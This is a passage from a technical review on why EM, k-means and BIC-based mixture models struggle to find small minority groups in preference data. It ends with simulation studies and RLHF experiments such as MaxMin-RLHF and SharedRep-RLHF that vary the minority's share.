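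After 100 rounds, EM put the small component's average at −0.5 and its weight at 5.9%. The small group makes up 2.5% of the data, so more than half of that weight must have come from the majority. EM also estimated the small component's variance as 23, compared with a true value of 6.25. The component had become wide enough to cover both the small group and part of the majority. A Bradley–Terry component has no separate variance to inflate, but it can still drift, as in the trace above.

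When Naim and Gildea changed only the group sizes, making them equal, EM came close to the true values in 12 rounds. When they kept the small group at 2.5% but doubled the separation, it took 23 rounds. Neither a small share nor moderate overlap caused the problem alone. Even in the difficult case, EM usually reached the true values if it ran for many more rounds, so it was not stuck at a local optimum.

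EM slows down when the likelihood is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Naim and Gildea measured this with the condition number, which is roughly the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest. For groups 3.3 standard deviations apart, the condition number rose sharply as one group's share approached 1%. For groups at least 6.7 standard deviations apart, it barely changed. When groups overlap, moving the small component changes the likelihood very little, because the component fits nearby majority members in place of the minority members it no longer fits.

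The error table for the running example in the previous section gives a rough idea of how slow EM can be. Close to the solution, each round of EM removes a fraction of the error that is left. In the slowest direction, this fraction is at most the share of information that remains when memberships are hidden. With four answers each, hiding the memberships and the majority's rate raised the best possible error from 1.6 to 15 percentage points. The remaining share is therefore at most $(1.6/15)^2$, or about 1%, and halving the error takes at least about 60 rounds. With ten answers each, the share is at most 15%, and halving the error can take as few as four or five rounds. EM needs the most rounds on the datasets in which a small group is hardest to estimate.

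### Annealing

Naim and Gildea's remedy changes the E-step by raising each term to a power $b$ before normalising:

$$w_{ik} \propto \Big(\pi_k\prod_{j}\sigma(y_{ij}\,d_{kj})\Big)^{b}.$$

This formula is for Bradley–Terry components, whereas Naim and Gildea use Gaussian ones. Ordinary EM has $b=1$. Each person belongs equally to every component as $b$ approaches zero, and entirely to the best-fitting one as $b$ becomes very large. Standard annealing starts near zero and rises slowly to 1, which smooths the likelihood and helps avoid poor local optima. Naim and Gildea raise $b$ above 1 before returning to it, for example with values of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0.

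Values of $b$ above 1 speed up convergence because they reduce the overlap between components. If the odds that someone belongs to the minority are 1 to 10, ordinary EM counts 9.1% of that person towards the minority component. With $b=1.2$ it counts 5.9%. The reduction matters because a large majority supplies many of these small contributions. The schedule starts low because staying above 1 throughout would make the likelihood more irregular and poor local optima more common. The method also adds a little noise to the components' averages after each round, since components that merge at low $b$ would otherwise never separate.

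They tested annealing on a two-group mixture of 200,000 and 200 points, a four-group mixture whose smallest group had 150 of about 300,000 points, and images of handwritten digits with 5,000 fours and 250 eights. Annealing converged much faster than ordinary EM. BFGS, a standard general-purpose optimiser, was slightly faster than annealing in its best runs, but it often ended in a poor solution that gave one or more components zero weight, especially with four groups. On average, annealing did best. However, the annealing schedule needs tuning, and more complicated data need a slower schedule.

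### Local optima

More rounds do not help if the algorithm has reached a local optimum. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016) proved in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* that bad local optima exist even with unlimited data, well-separated groups of equal size, and a model with the right number of components and the right shares.

Their simplest example has three groups on a line. Two are centred at $-R$ and $R$, and the third is much further away. A fit can place one component halfway between the first two groups and the other two components on the third group. Improving this fit requires moving a component from the third group to the first two, but every small step lowers the likelihood because the component leaves the data it describes before it reaches any others. As $R$ grows, this local optimum becomes arbitrarily worse than the true solution.

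Jin and colleagues' other main theorem bounds how often EM gets stuck when each component starts at a randomly chosen data point, a common practice. They arrange the groups in two distant clusters, each containing two smaller clusters, and so on. A component that starts in one cluster stays there, so EM can succeed only if the start places the right number of components in each cluster at every level. For $k$ groups, the probability of failure is at least $1-e^{-ck}$ for some constant $c$, so the number of restarts needed for a reasonable chance of success grows exponentially with $k$.

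*Local Minima Structures in Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) shows that, for well-separated groups, local optima generally have the structure in Jin and colleagues' example. One component covers several groups, or several components share one group, and a component may have almost no data near it. Absorption occurs when one component covers both a large group and a small one.

These theorems have limited bearing on small minorities. The failure theorem requires at least three groups, and the failure becomes severe only when there are many. For two components, Jin and colleagues saw no bad local optima in the equal-sized example they plotted. Later work proved that EM converges to the truth from random starts in standard two-component settings, as *Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes. Jin and colleagues also fix every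 component's weight at its true value. By continuity, their local optima should survive small changes in the groups' shares, but this doesn't cover a 98–2 split where the algorithm must also estimate the weights.

Unequal group sizes make random starts less likely to find the small group. If a two-component fit starts from two randomly chosen annotators, both belong to the majority 96% of the time. It takes about 75 restarts to have a 95% chance that at least one includes a minority member. A start without a minority member can still succeed if the groups overlap, because a component can move gradually towards the minority. If the groups are well separated, the component may be unable to reach it.

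Restarts help only if the analyst can recognise the best result. In the running example with ten answers per annotator, the true mixture has a log-likelihood about 112 higher than a single group at 69.2%. This is strong evidence in total, but the difference is only 0.011 per annotator, so an analyst who looks at average loss could easily dismiss it.

### Does imbalance make EM faster?

*The EM Algorithm is Adaptively-Optimal for Unbalanced Symmetric Gaussian Mixtures* (Weinberger and Bresler, 2021) appears to contradict the results above. It proves that EM reaches nearly the best possible accuracy for two groups of unequal size, and that with unlimited data it converges faster as the groups become more unequal.

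In the model, the larger group has average θ and the smaller group has average −θ. The analyst knows both shares and has to estimate only θ. If ρ is the difference between the shares, the average score of the whole population is ρθ, which points in the same direction as θ. The algorithm can therefore start from an estimate of zero. In the first round, everyone's membership probabilities equal the known shares, and the update gives ρ times the average score, or ρ²θ. For a 2% minority, ρ is 0.96, so the first estimate is about 0.92θ. If the groups are equal, ρ is zero and the estimate stays at zero in every round.

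The symmetry makes this possible. Once the algorithm knows where the majority is, it also knows where the minority is, so it doesn't need to find any minority members. For scores in $d$ dimensions, the error in θ is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\max(\rho,\lVert\theta\rVert)}\sqrt{\frac dn},$$

up to logarithmic factors, when the imbalance is not too small. This formula does not contain the 1/ε from the contamination model of Gadat and colleagues, in which the minority could be anywhere. With 10,000 annotators, a 2% minority and a separation of 1, that model gave an error of about 0.5, while the symmetric one gives about 0.01. All 10,000 people help to locate θ, not only the 200 in the minority.

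The groups in the running example are mirror images, with rates of 70% and 30%. An analyst who knew they were mirror images and knew their shares could work out both rates from the pooled 69.2%, even with only one answer per person. Real minorities are unlikely to want the exact opposite of the majority on every comparison, and an analyst who assumed they did would describe a minority confidently without having checked the data for one.

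Even in this model, EM can fail if the initial guess points away from θ. The component with 98% of the weight then starts on the opposite side from most of the data, and because the weights are fixed, the two components can't swap them. Weinberger and Bresler show that, for some parameter values, EM then converges to a stable but wrong solution. This solution does not exist when the groups are equal in size, and starting EM at zero avoids it.

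When each group's average can vary freely, the guarantees get worse as the smallest group shrinks. Zhao, Li and Sun (2018), in *Statistical Convergence of the EM Algorithm on Gaussian Mixture Models*, studied mixtures of any number of groups with known shares. If EM starts close enough to the true averages, its error at least halves each round until it reaches a limit set by the sample size. Their bound on that limit is proportional to $1/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the smallest group's share, so the bound is ten times larger for a 2% group than for a 20% group. The region of starting points covered by the guarantee also shrinks, but only logarithmically.

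The theorem's conditions are far from those of typical preference data. One version requires a separation of at least 30 for single scores, which in the running example would take almost 1,200 contested comparisons per person. The paper's simulations used a separation of 2, with five groups, 8,000 samples and good starting points. EM was slower, less accurate and more variable from run to run when the groups' shares ranged from 6.7% to 33% than when each was 20%. Faster convergence under imbalance therefore seems to depend on the assumption that the groups mirror each other.

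### Hard assignment

Some methods for fitting several reward models, including the one from Chakraborty and colleagues, replace the E-step with a hard assignment of each annotator to one component:

$$k(i) = \arg\max_k \prod_j \sigma(y_{ij}\,d_{kj}).$$

The M-step then fits each reward model to its assigned annotators. The assignment formula leaves out the weight $\pi_k$, so it gives a component that describes 2% of people the same prior probability as one that describes 98%. This matters little if the groups are equal in size, as they were when Chakraborty and colleagues ran the algorithm.

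In the running example with ten answers each, suppose the algorithm starts with the true rates. It assigns anyone who chose the second response at least six times to the minority component. That includes about 170 of the 200 minority members, but also about 464 majority members. Another 1,029 people chose each response five times, and the rule cannot separate them.

The algorithm starts at the true rates but moves away from them. Even if all ties go to the majority component, the first M-step raises the minority component's rate from 30% to 34%. The boundary between the components then moves, and in the second round everyone who chose the second response five times joins the minority component, after which the assignments stop changing.

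Including the weights produces a different error. The rule then becomes Bayes' rule from the previous section, which assigns only 92 people to the minority. Refitting and repeating does not change this group. The two variants compare as follows:

| | People in the second component | Minority members among them | Component's rate of choosing the first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard assignment without weights | 1,663 | 191 | 44% |
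| Hard assignment with weights | 92 | 77 | 16% |
| True minority | 200 | 200 | 30% |

Without weights, the component is nearly 90% majority members, and its preferences look much weaker than the minority's. Adding weights makes the component mostly correct, but it is then too small and its preferences look too strong. A larger sample does not remove this kind of error (see the previous section).

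More answers per person help. With 20 answers each, the first round without weights would assign about 190 minority members and 168 majority members to the minority component. That mix is still a poor basis for a reward model meant to represent the minority.

Hard assignment also has local optima of the kind described above. *Structures of Spurious Local Minima in $k$-means* (2020) proves this for k-means, a clustering method that assigns each point to the nearest centre. In *The Sign Estimator* (2025), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias tested Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm for reward models on 4,000 simulated users with five comparisons each. Two components estimated the population's average preferences better than one, but three or five did worse. Aouad and colleagues suggest that splitting the data made the estimates noisier, or that the algorithm converged to false solutions. Their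 experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and they did not measure whether the algorithm recovered any particular group.

A compromise is to assign each person to a group at random, according to their membership probabilities, and then refit. Nguyen and Zhang compared this with exact EM for rankings and found that random assignment gave worse estimates without saving much time.

### Better starting points

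The components must at least start with different preferences. Zhao and colleagues note that two identical components never separate, because both fit every annotator equally well. Someone who initialises each component with a copy of a pooled reward model therefore has to change the copies, as Aouad and colleagues did by adding random noise to the pooled estimate. Small random changes allow the components to separate, but they are unlikely to point towards a 2% group's preferences in a model with thousands of parameters.

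Nguyen and Zhang instead use the data to choose EM's starting point. They turn each ranking into a list of pairwise outcomes, find the directions in which these lists vary most, and cluster the rankings along those directions with k-means. They then estimate scores from the pairwise choice rates in each cluster. In simulations with 100 items, of which only five differed between groups, this consistently gave better starting estimates than random initialisation. However, the accuracy guarantee assumes the groups are equal in size, and k-means tends to produce clusters of similar size. Nguyen and Zhang also leave open how close the starting point must be for EM to reach the true solution.

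For a small group, it may be better to start with a component that is too small and too extreme. In the running example, an analyst could begin with the 92 people who chose the second response at least eight times. The log-likelihood of that start is only about 15 below that of the true parameters, whereas the fit from equal weights was still 39 below after four rounds. The first round of ordinary EM then moves the rate in the right direction, from 16% to 19%. Choosing such a start is easy here because there is only one kind of comparison. With many kinds, the analyst would first have to find a direction in which some annotators are unusual, and would probably need to try several.

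### Extra components

Another remedy is to fit more components than there are groups. Zhou and colleagues proved that this can eliminate the problem of bad local optima for gradient EM, which replaces the full M-step with a small step in the direction that improves the fit. If there are $k$ well-separated groups, a number of components proportional to $k\log k$ is enough for gradient EM to converge to the truth from a random start with high probability. The algorithm starts each component at a random data point and adjusts all the weights to be nearly optimal after every step.

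If the groups are the same size, about $k \log k$ random points are enough to include at least one from each group. Small groups need many more. A 95% chance of including someone from a 2% group requires 149 components, each started at a random point. A start inside the group may not be necessary, but this argument for extra components is weaker without one.

The separation condition is also demanding, because the distance between groups must exceed a large constant times $\sqrt{dN}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $N$ the number of components. With single scores and 149 components, the square root alone is 12.2, which corresponds to almost 200 contested comparisons per person. The condition also includes the smallest share, but only inside a logarithm. Zhou and colleagues regard the condition as a starting point that future work could weaken.

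Extra components can slow down fitting. When several of them describe the same group, they can move apart with little effect on the likelihood, as long as their average stays the same. *Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures* (Wang, Charisopoulos and Fazel, 2026) illustrates this by fitting two equal components to a single group. The loss grows with the square of the distance when both components move away from the group's centre together, but only with the fourth power when they move in opposite directions. The loss is so flat along these opposite directions near the solution that ordinary gradient steps keep shrinking.

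Wang and colleagues solve this by alternating several short steps with one long one. The short steps bring the components' average close to the group's centre, and the long step then moves the components closer together. In a simple model, each long step removes a quarter of the remaining distance, so the error shrinks at a steady rate.

This works exactly only if the components that describe each group have the right total weight. Otherwise the guaranteed loss is proportional to the square of the largest relative error in any group's weight. An error of one percentage point is about 1% of the weight of a 98% group but 50% of the weight of a 2% group, so the smallest group often determines the guarantee. The full algorithm also updates the weights, which reduces these errors.

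After the fit, the analyst has to remove the components that do not describe a group. Both papers discuss pruning redundant components, and Wang and colleagues suggest removing those whose weights fall below a threshold. A threshold of 5% would delete a 2% group that the algorithm had correctly found. A lower threshold would keep the group, but weight does not reliably distinguish real components from false ones. In the four-component fit to two equal groups described earlier, the two false components had weights of about 10%, five times the minority's share in the running example.

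## Simulation studies in which the true groups are known

Most of the proofs so far describe samples that grow without limit, or guarantee success only under conditions that few datasets meet. Simulations can show what happens with 100 or 1,000 people, several groups and the software that researchers use. The researcher invents a population, draws a sample from it, fits a mixture, compares the result with the true groups, and usually repeats this many times.

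Most simulations are limited because they fit a model of the same form as the one that generated the data. Members of a simulated group typically have identical preferences, and their answers differ only by chance. Real people vary more, so we treat the success rates below as closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

### Which tests detect a very small group

Laurent and colleagues compared four tests on samples of 100 scores, with minority shares from 5% to 45%. They drew 100,000 samples for each setting. Their own test, described earlier, uses the distances between the highest and lowest scores. The others were higher criticism, the variance test and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between the observed distribution of scores and the one expected without a minority.

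When the analyst knew the majority's average, the distance-based test and higher criticism did equally well at the smallest minority shares, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did badly. Higher criticism became less effective as the minority grew. This may be partly because Laurent and colleagues used the version that includes the very smallest p-values, which needs a high cut-off to avoid false alarms. When the majority's average was unknown, the distance-based test and the variance test were both competitive throughout.

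The variance test performed well only when the minority was a reasonable size. In a separate comparison, Laurent and colleagues drew samples of 1,000 people with a minority share of 0.1%, or an average of one minority member per sample. The last column converts each separation into the number of contested comparisons each annotator would need to make in the running example.

| Separation Δ | Detected by distance-based test | Detected by variance test | Contested comparisons each |
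|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 6% | 5 |
| 4 | 30% | 11% | 21 |
| 6 | 61% | 24% | 47 |
| 8 | 65% | 40% | 84 |

The distance-based test's detection rate levels off at 65% because about 37% of the samples contain no minority members. A test with a 5% false alarm rate can reach a detection rate of at most 63% plus 5% of the remaining 37%, or about 65%. Only a larger sample would raise this limit, because more answers per person would not add minority members to the sample.

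For a group this rare, the theoretical detection boundary is a separation of about 3.7. At a separation of 4, slightly above the boundary, even the better test misses the group 70% of the time. This result agrees with the earlier calculations for samples of realistic size.

### Latent classes in survey data

Social scientists call a mixture model for yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers a latent class analysis, and one for numerical answers a latent profile analysis. The running example with linked answers is a latent class model with two classes, so simulations from this field apply to it quite directly.

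In *Is adding more indicators to a latent class analysis beneficial or detrimental?*, Wurpts and Geiser (2014) simulated samples of 70 to 2,000 people who each answered 4 to 12 yes-or-no questions. The smallest class was a third of the population when there were two classes and a fifth when there were three. On the weakest questions, members of a class said yes either 70% or 30% of the time, as in the running example. On the strongest, they said yes either 90% or 10% of the time. The study tested 1,428 combinations of settings, most of them with 1,000 samples each.

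Larger samples, more questions and better questions tended to make the fit more reliable and its estimates less biased. More or better questions could sometimes compensate for a small sample. The correlation test from the section on detection boundaries gives a rough idea of why. In the two-class design, where half of the questions are contested, 500 people answering four of the weakest questions give an expected z-score of 3.2, while 70 people answering twelve questions give 4.7. These figures assume that the analyst knows which questions are contested.

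None of the simulated classes was close to 2% of the population. For a 2% class in the study's largest sample, the same formula gives an expected z-score of only 2.5 with twelve of the weakest questions and about 21 with twelve of the strongest. The quality of the questions can therefore matter more than anything else in the design when the minority is small.

Wurpts and Geiser also made the fitting easier than it would be in practice. They started the algorithm at the true parameter values, which largely avoided local optima, and gave it the correct number of classes. They replaced samples in which the fit did not converge or the fitted classes could not be matched to the true ones, and dropped any setting in which more than half of the initial samples were unusable. Their results therefore show how well a fit estimates classes once it has roughly found them, but are less informative about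 how often it would find them.

Another problem with small classes is that some estimated rates can be exactly 0% or 100%. A class that makes up a fifth of a 70-person sample has 14 members. If each says yes to a question with probability 0.9, there is a 23% chance that all 14 do, and the estimated rate would then be 100% even if the analyst knew who belonged to the class. In a Bradley–Terry model, a rate of 100% corresponds to an infinite score gap. Wurpts and Geiser note that the usual standard errors are not available for such estimates.

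Adding a known characteristic that predicts class membership, such as age or profession, generally improved the fit, especially when it was a strong predictor. But the estimates of how strongly it predicted membership were noticeably biased. Detecting that relationship can also take a fairly large sample. In *Statistical power of likelihood ratio and Wald tests in latent class models*, with two equal classes and six strong questions, an 80% chance of detecting the relationship required 143 people when it was strong, 527 when it was moderate and 1,434 when it was weak. More people were needed when the classes were unequal or the questions were weaker.

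Preference models usually describe responses by their features and let each group weigh the features differently. This makes them a type of regression mixture, in which the classes differ in how an outcome depends on other variables. *The effects of sample size on the estimation of regression mixture models* used simulated data and repeated samples from a real dataset. It found that very large samples may be needed when the classes are close together, and that small samples can produce spurious results. Fits were less stable when outcomes were recorded in ordered categories than when they were numerical. Choices between two responses have only two categories, so models of them are probably at least as hard to fit.

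### Rankings with a small group

Rankings are closer to preference data than surveys are. In *Bayesian Plackett–Luce latent block models for ranked data*, Santi, Friel and Vitelli (2026) developed a method that sorts people into groups and items into blocks at the same time, and estimates how many groups and blocks there are. Within each group of people, all items in a block have the same score.

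Their main simulation had 120 people in three groups and 160 items in four blocks. Each person ranked either their top 16 items or their top 64. In half the settings, the groups were equal in size, and in the other half they had 60, 45 and 15 members, so the smallest was 12.5% of the sample. The score gap between neighbouring groups or blocks was 0.5, 0.7 or 1.1. If two items differ by these amounts, a person prefers the higher-scoring one 62%, 67% or 75% of the time.

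Santi and colleagues ran the algorithm twice on each dataset, from very different starting points, and reported accuracy only if both runs found the same numbers of groups and blocks. The last column below gives the F1 score for recovering the group of 15. F1 combines the fraction of the group's members that the method found with the fraction of the matching cluster that belonged to the group, and equals 1 for perfect recovery.

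| Score gap | Items ranked | Runs agreed, equal groups | Runs agreed, unequal groups | F1 for the group of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | not reported |
| 0.7 | 16 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | 16 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 64 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 64 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 1.00 |

When the runs agreed, the method almost always recovered the group of 15. The runs agreed for 35 of the 48 datasets with equal groups and 28 of the 48 with unequal ones. This suggests that imbalance makes the fit less reliable, but the difference could be due to chance. Across the whole study, the runs disagreed more often about the number of item blocks than about the number of groups of people.

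These people gave far more information than most annotators do. A top-16 ranking of 160 items consists of 16 successive choices, each from at least 145 options, and implies the order of 2,424 pairs. The simulation therefore supports the view that 15 people can be enough to find a group if each has revealed a great deal about their preferences. It provides little evidence about whether a group of 200 people could be found if each had given two answers.

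In a smaller check, the same researchers generated five datasets with 120 people in three groups of random size, and each person ranked 40 items. The method sorted the items almost perfectly, but in at least one dataset it found two groups of people instead of three.

Santi and colleagues also tested the method on data that did not fit its model. They gave the items within each block slightly different scores, although the model treated them as equal. The method still sorted the people correctly, but it created false blocks to account for the differences between items. With unequal groups and the larger of two amounts of variation, its accuracy at sorting items fell from 0.97 to 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Ordinary variation among the people in a group might similarly lead a model to create false groups of people, though the study did not test this.

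### Why k-means divides the majority

Several methods for preference data use k-means clustering, at least to find a starting point. K-means chooses clusters that minimize the total squared distance between people and the centre of their cluster. Splitting a large group in half moves the centres slightly closer to thousands of people, which can reduce the total more than giving a few distant people their own cluster. The best solution by this criterion may therefore have clusters of similar size even when the real groups are very unequal.

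In the running example with ten answers per annotator, we can cluster annotators by how often they chose the second response. The best two-cluster solution puts the 6,368 annotators who chose it three times or fewer in one cluster and the remaining 3,632 in another. The second cluster contains 198 of the 200 minority members, but they make up only about 5% of it. Its members chose the second response 47% of the time on average, compared with the minority's true rate of 70%.

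We calculate that, for bell-shaped scores and a 2% minority, k-means isolates the minority only if the separation exceeds about 6.7, which corresponds to about 58 contested comparisons per person. Below this separation, splitting the majority gives a smaller total squared distance, which is what k-means minimizes, so restarting the algorithm to find a better solution does not help. The best assignment rule finds half of the minority with just over ten contested comparisons per person.

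Increasing the number of clusters can eventually produce one near the minority, but at moderate separations that cluster will also contain many of the majority's high scorers. This happens because the clustering criterion doesn't account for how large each group is or how much its members should vary. A mixture model estimates the groups' sizes and uses them to assign people, so it can describe a small group next to a large one if the fitting algorithm finds that solution.

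### How a penalty for complexity can remove a real group

Adding a component to a mixture can only improve its best fit to the data, so analysts need some way to decide when to stop. The most common one is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which accepts extra parameters only if they raise the log-likelihood by more than

$$\frac{q}{2}\log n,$$

where $q$ is the number of extra parameters and $n$ is the number of people.

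With ten answers from each of 10,000 annotators, the true mixture in the running example has a log-likelihood about 112 higher than a single-group model. The second component adds two parameters, its rate and its weight, so BIC requires an improvement of 9.2, far less than the actual gain. With 300 annotators, about six of them from the minority, the expected improvement is only about 4, below the required 5.7, so BIC would usually choose a single group.

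The penalty grows quickly in more realistic models. Suppose that the comparisons vary and each group has 50 preference parameters instead of one, but the groups still choose the first response 70% and 30% of the time. The second component now adds 51 parameters, so BIC requires an improvement of 235. The true groups still provide about 112, and fitting noise with the extra parameters adds about 25. BIC therefore removes the minority, even though the likelihood favours it by a wide margin. Under these assumptions, BIC keeps the 2% group only if each component has about 26 preference parameters or fewer. Setting $n$ to the number of comparisons instead of the number of people raises the penalty to 294.

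Akaike's information criterion (AIC) requires an improvement of only one unit per parameter, or 51 in this case, so it would keep the group, but it also accepts groups that don't exist more often. *Class Enumeration and Parameter Recovery of Growth Mixture Modeling* simulated two classes of people whose scores changed over time. In one setting with 80 people in one class and 20 in the other, BIC chose two classes in nearly every sample. AIC added a false third class in 19% of samples, and a version of BIC with a weaker penalty did so in 47%. In a different setting, BIC missed the second class in 59% of samples when each class had 50 people, but in only 2% when each had 100. The change can be this abrupt because the evidence grows in proportion to the number of people, while the penalty grows only with its logarithm.

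The prior in a Bayesian method can impose a similar penalty. Santi and colleagues use a prior under which people are more likely to join large groups than small ones. With the setting from the paper's analysis of real data, if 9,999 annotators already belong to one group, the prior probability that the next person starts a new group is about 1 in 200 million. In the running example, even choosing the second response ten times out of ten is only about 4,800 times more likely for a minority member than for a majority member. An algorithm that reassigns people one at a time would therefore almost never start the minority's group. Santi and colleagues include steps that split or merge whole groups, which can move many people at once.

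Another approach is the bootstrap likelihood ratio test, which estimates how much improvement noise would produce:

1. Fit the model with and without the extra class, and record the improvement in the log-likelihood.
2. Generate many artificial datasets from the fit without the extra class.
3. Fit both models to each artificial dataset, and record the improvement each time.
4. Accept the extra class if the improvement in the real data is larger than nearly all of the others.

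The bootstrap likelihood ratio test takes much more computing than BIC, but it does not apply a fixed penalty per parameter. *Power analysis for the bootstrap likelihood ratio test* gives a faster way to estimate how many people the test needs, and finds that its power depends mainly on the separation between classes. The test still assumes that the model has the right form for each class, so it can report a second class when there is only ordinary variation within one group.

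### Minimum class sizes

Some researchers also reject any solution whose smallest class falls below a fixed size, often 5% of the sample. Their concern is reasonable, because small classes are hard to estimate and may consist of a few unusual people. But neither the theory nor the simulations give a reason to choose 5%. Whether a class can be detected depends on the number of people in it, how much each has revealed about their preferences, and how different they are from everyone else.

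As the previous section noted, a 5% threshold can delete a real 2% group and keep false components. With 200 annotators giving four answers each, it would also accept a 5% minority, even though the correlation test has an expected z-score of only 1.2 and the data provide little evidence that the group exists.

General rules about sample size have similar problems. Wurpts and Geiser point out that a recommendation to use at least 500 people for latent class analysis had no direct empirical evidence behind it. They also cite a simulation of a related clustering method in which the standard criteria chose the right number of clusters only 42% of the time, even with 1,000 people.

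Class size can still affect which solution researchers report. *Digital-Use/Efficiency Phenotypes Versus Professional Role in Explaining Perceived Digital Benefit* (2026) analysed twelve yes-or-no answers from staff in anaesthesia and intensive care. BIC was best with two classes, while two other measures kept improving up to four. The researchers chose three, partly because the smallest class in the four-class solution had only 14 people. They described their choice as a compromise and repeated the main analysis with two and four classes. This seems to us much better than discarding the small class.

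Santi and colleagues' analysis of tumour samples is an unusually clear test of the 5% rule, because the clusters can be checked against cancer type, which comes from outside the model. They ranked genes by activity in 2,617 samples from 12 types of cancer, and their method found 19 clusters, ten of which each contained less than 5% of the samples. One of the ten had 99 samples, all from glioblastoma, a brain cancer, so the rule would have deleted a real group. The smallest cluster had only five samples, from more than one type of cancer, and may well have been made up of samples that fit no other cluster. Such small clusters could be so distinct because each sample supplied a ranking of 500 genes.

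## Language-model experiments that vary the size of the minority

The smallest group in the survey and ranking simulations was always larger than 2%. Some language-model experiments use minorities of 1% or 5% of the data, but the researchers supply the group labels. Experiments in which an algorithm has to find the groups have mostly used much larger minorities.

### Training for the worst-off group

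MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues introduced, is the starting point for most of this work. Its first stage fits one reward model per group, using the hard-assignment version of EM. Its second stage trains a single language model π to maximise

$$\min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r_u(x,y)$ is group $u$'s score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the last term penalises drifting too far from the original model. In each round, the algorithm computes every group's average score for the current responses, picks the group with the lowest average, and updates the language model to raise that group's score.

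Because of the minimum, a group's size matters only in the first stage, which has to find the group and collect enough of its data to fit a reward model. If the first stage absorbs a small group into a larger one, no reward model represents the small group, and the second stage cannot protect it.

The choice of the worst-off group is also somewhat arbitrary, because comparisons determine only score differences and the ranking of groups therefore depends partly on each reward model's zero point. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this in a related method by minimising the largest regret, which is the difference between a group's average score under the best model for that group and under the shared model. Any constant added to a group's scores cancels in that difference.

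Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF with GPT-2, a small, old language model, which continued film reviews from the IMDb dataset. The majority, 80% of the data, preferred positive reviews, and the other 20% preferred short ones. A single reward model led to positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was a fairly easy case, since one review can satisfy both groups. The paper reports no clustering results for this experiment.

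The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators from written descriptions of their preferences. To show the problem with a single reward model, the researchers trained one on mixtures of two groups in different ratios. The last column below gives the average accuracy across the two groups, weighted by their shares of the training data.

| Minority share | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Accuracy over the whole population |
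|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 33% | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 14% | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 9% | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Most of the minority's loss in accuracy occurs as its share falls from 50% to 33%. At 33%, the pooled model already predicts the majority's preference on most comparisons where the two groups disagree, and shrinking the minority further makes only a modest difference. Accuracy over the whole population is almost the same at 9% as at 50%, so monitoring it alone would not reveal that the model had become less accurate than a coin toss for the minority.

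The paper then compares MaxMin-RLHF with models trained on a single reward. GPT-4 compared each model's responses to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B. Judged by the smaller group's preferences, MaxMin-RLHF won 57% of the time on average across three pairs of groups, while the single-reward model trained on a 10:1 mixture won 45%. Judged by the larger group's preferences, the win rates were similar, at 57% and 55%.

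This comparison favours MaxMin-RLHF, because its training data contained the two groups in equal numbers. The single-reward model trained on equal groups won 53% of the time when judged by the second group's preferences, so MaxMin-RLHF's gain at matched group proportions is about 4 points instead of 12. With only 50 prompts, chance could also account for a few points in any comparison.

Equal group sizes also made the clustering easier. The 60 training users came from two groups of 30, and the EM algorithm had put every user in the right cluster after its fourth round. This shows that the algorithm can work on simulated annotators with clearly different instructions. With a 10:1 ratio, 60 users would have included five or six from the minority, and with a 2% minority, only about one.

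### Shrinking a group whose members are known

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested how MaxMin-RLHF performs when the worst-off group is also small. They assumed the group behind every comparison is known, so each group's reward model trained on the correct data. Any loss in performance therefore comes from having little data or from training the language model, not from failing to detect the group.

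Their own method, SharedRep-RLHF, adds a layer that both groups share. A frozen language model turns each prompt and response into a list of $d$ features, $\phi(x,y)$. MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate set of $d$ weights for each group. SharedRep-RLHF first combines the $d$ features into $K$ shared traits and then learns how much each group cares about each trait:

$$r_u(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y),\, B\,w_u\rangle .$$

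All the data help to fit the matrix $B$, which defines the traits, but only group $u$'s data directly inform its weights $w_u$. Ideally, the model learns to recognize a trait such as conciseness from the majority's data, so it needs the minority's data only to estimate how much the minority values that trait.

In the main film-review experiment, the majority wanted concise reviews, and the minority scored reviews 70% on positive sentiment and 30% on conciseness. The table shows the average score each group would give the final model's reviews. The last row is for a model trained with the groups' true scores instead of estimated ones.

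| Minority share | Minority's score, MaxMin | Minority's score, SharedRep | Majority's score, MaxMin | Majority's score, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.445 | 0.693 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.567 | 0.670 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.592 | 0.767 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.523 | 0.750 |
| True scores | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.848 | 0.848 |

With MaxMin-RLHF, the minority's score falls steadily as its share shrinks, and SharedRep-RLHF does better at every share. Cutting the minority's share from 20% to 1% leaves it with a twentieth of the data, which should multiply the error in its reward model by about 4.5, but the gap between its score and the one achieved with true scores grows only from 0.135 to 0.218. Scarce data therefore seem to explain only part of the gap, and much of it must have another cause, such as imperfect training of the language model.

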